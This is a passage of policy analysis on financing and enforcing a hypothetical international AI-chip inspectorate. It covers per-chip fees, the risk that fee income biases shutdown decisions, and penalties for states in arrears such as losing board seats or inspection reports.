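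The fee would be easiest to collect when a manufacturer ships a chip. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and under the 2025 draft the inspectorate has to approve every transfer anyway, so it could withhold approval until the manufacturer paid. A one-off fee of $100 per chip would cover the budget if sales reached 3 million chips a year. Income would rise and fall with sales, and the draft lets the Council limit production, so the inspectorate would still need dues or a reserve for years when sales are low.

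Fees have two serious drawbacks. The first is that an inspectorate funded by fees would have an interest in keeping the industry large, and it might hesitate to order a shutdown that cut its own income. Members could reduce this risk by fixing the rate in the treaty and paying any surplus into the reserve. The second is that Congress might well see a fee on Nvidia as a UN tax on Americans, which it objected to in the Helms–Biden law. If the US government collected the fee and passed it on, Congress could withhold it like any other contribution.

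Losing a seat on the governing board would be a stronger penalty than Article 19 if the board controls inspections. The penalty should be automatic, because the debtor's allies would otherwise have to vote for it, and it should apply after one year of arrears instead of two. A state could first face a milder penalty, such as losing the right to request challenge inspections of other states. On the UN scale, a one-year limit would halve the arrears that the United States and China could run up before losing their seats, from $252 million to $126 million.

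The harshest penalty would be to stop sending a country in arrears the inspection reports on other countries. A leading AI state would care more about losing these reports than about losing its vote, since they are its main benefit from the agreement. Withholding them would also be the most dangerous penalty, because a government that could no longer check on its rival would have a reason to resume the training the agreement forbids.
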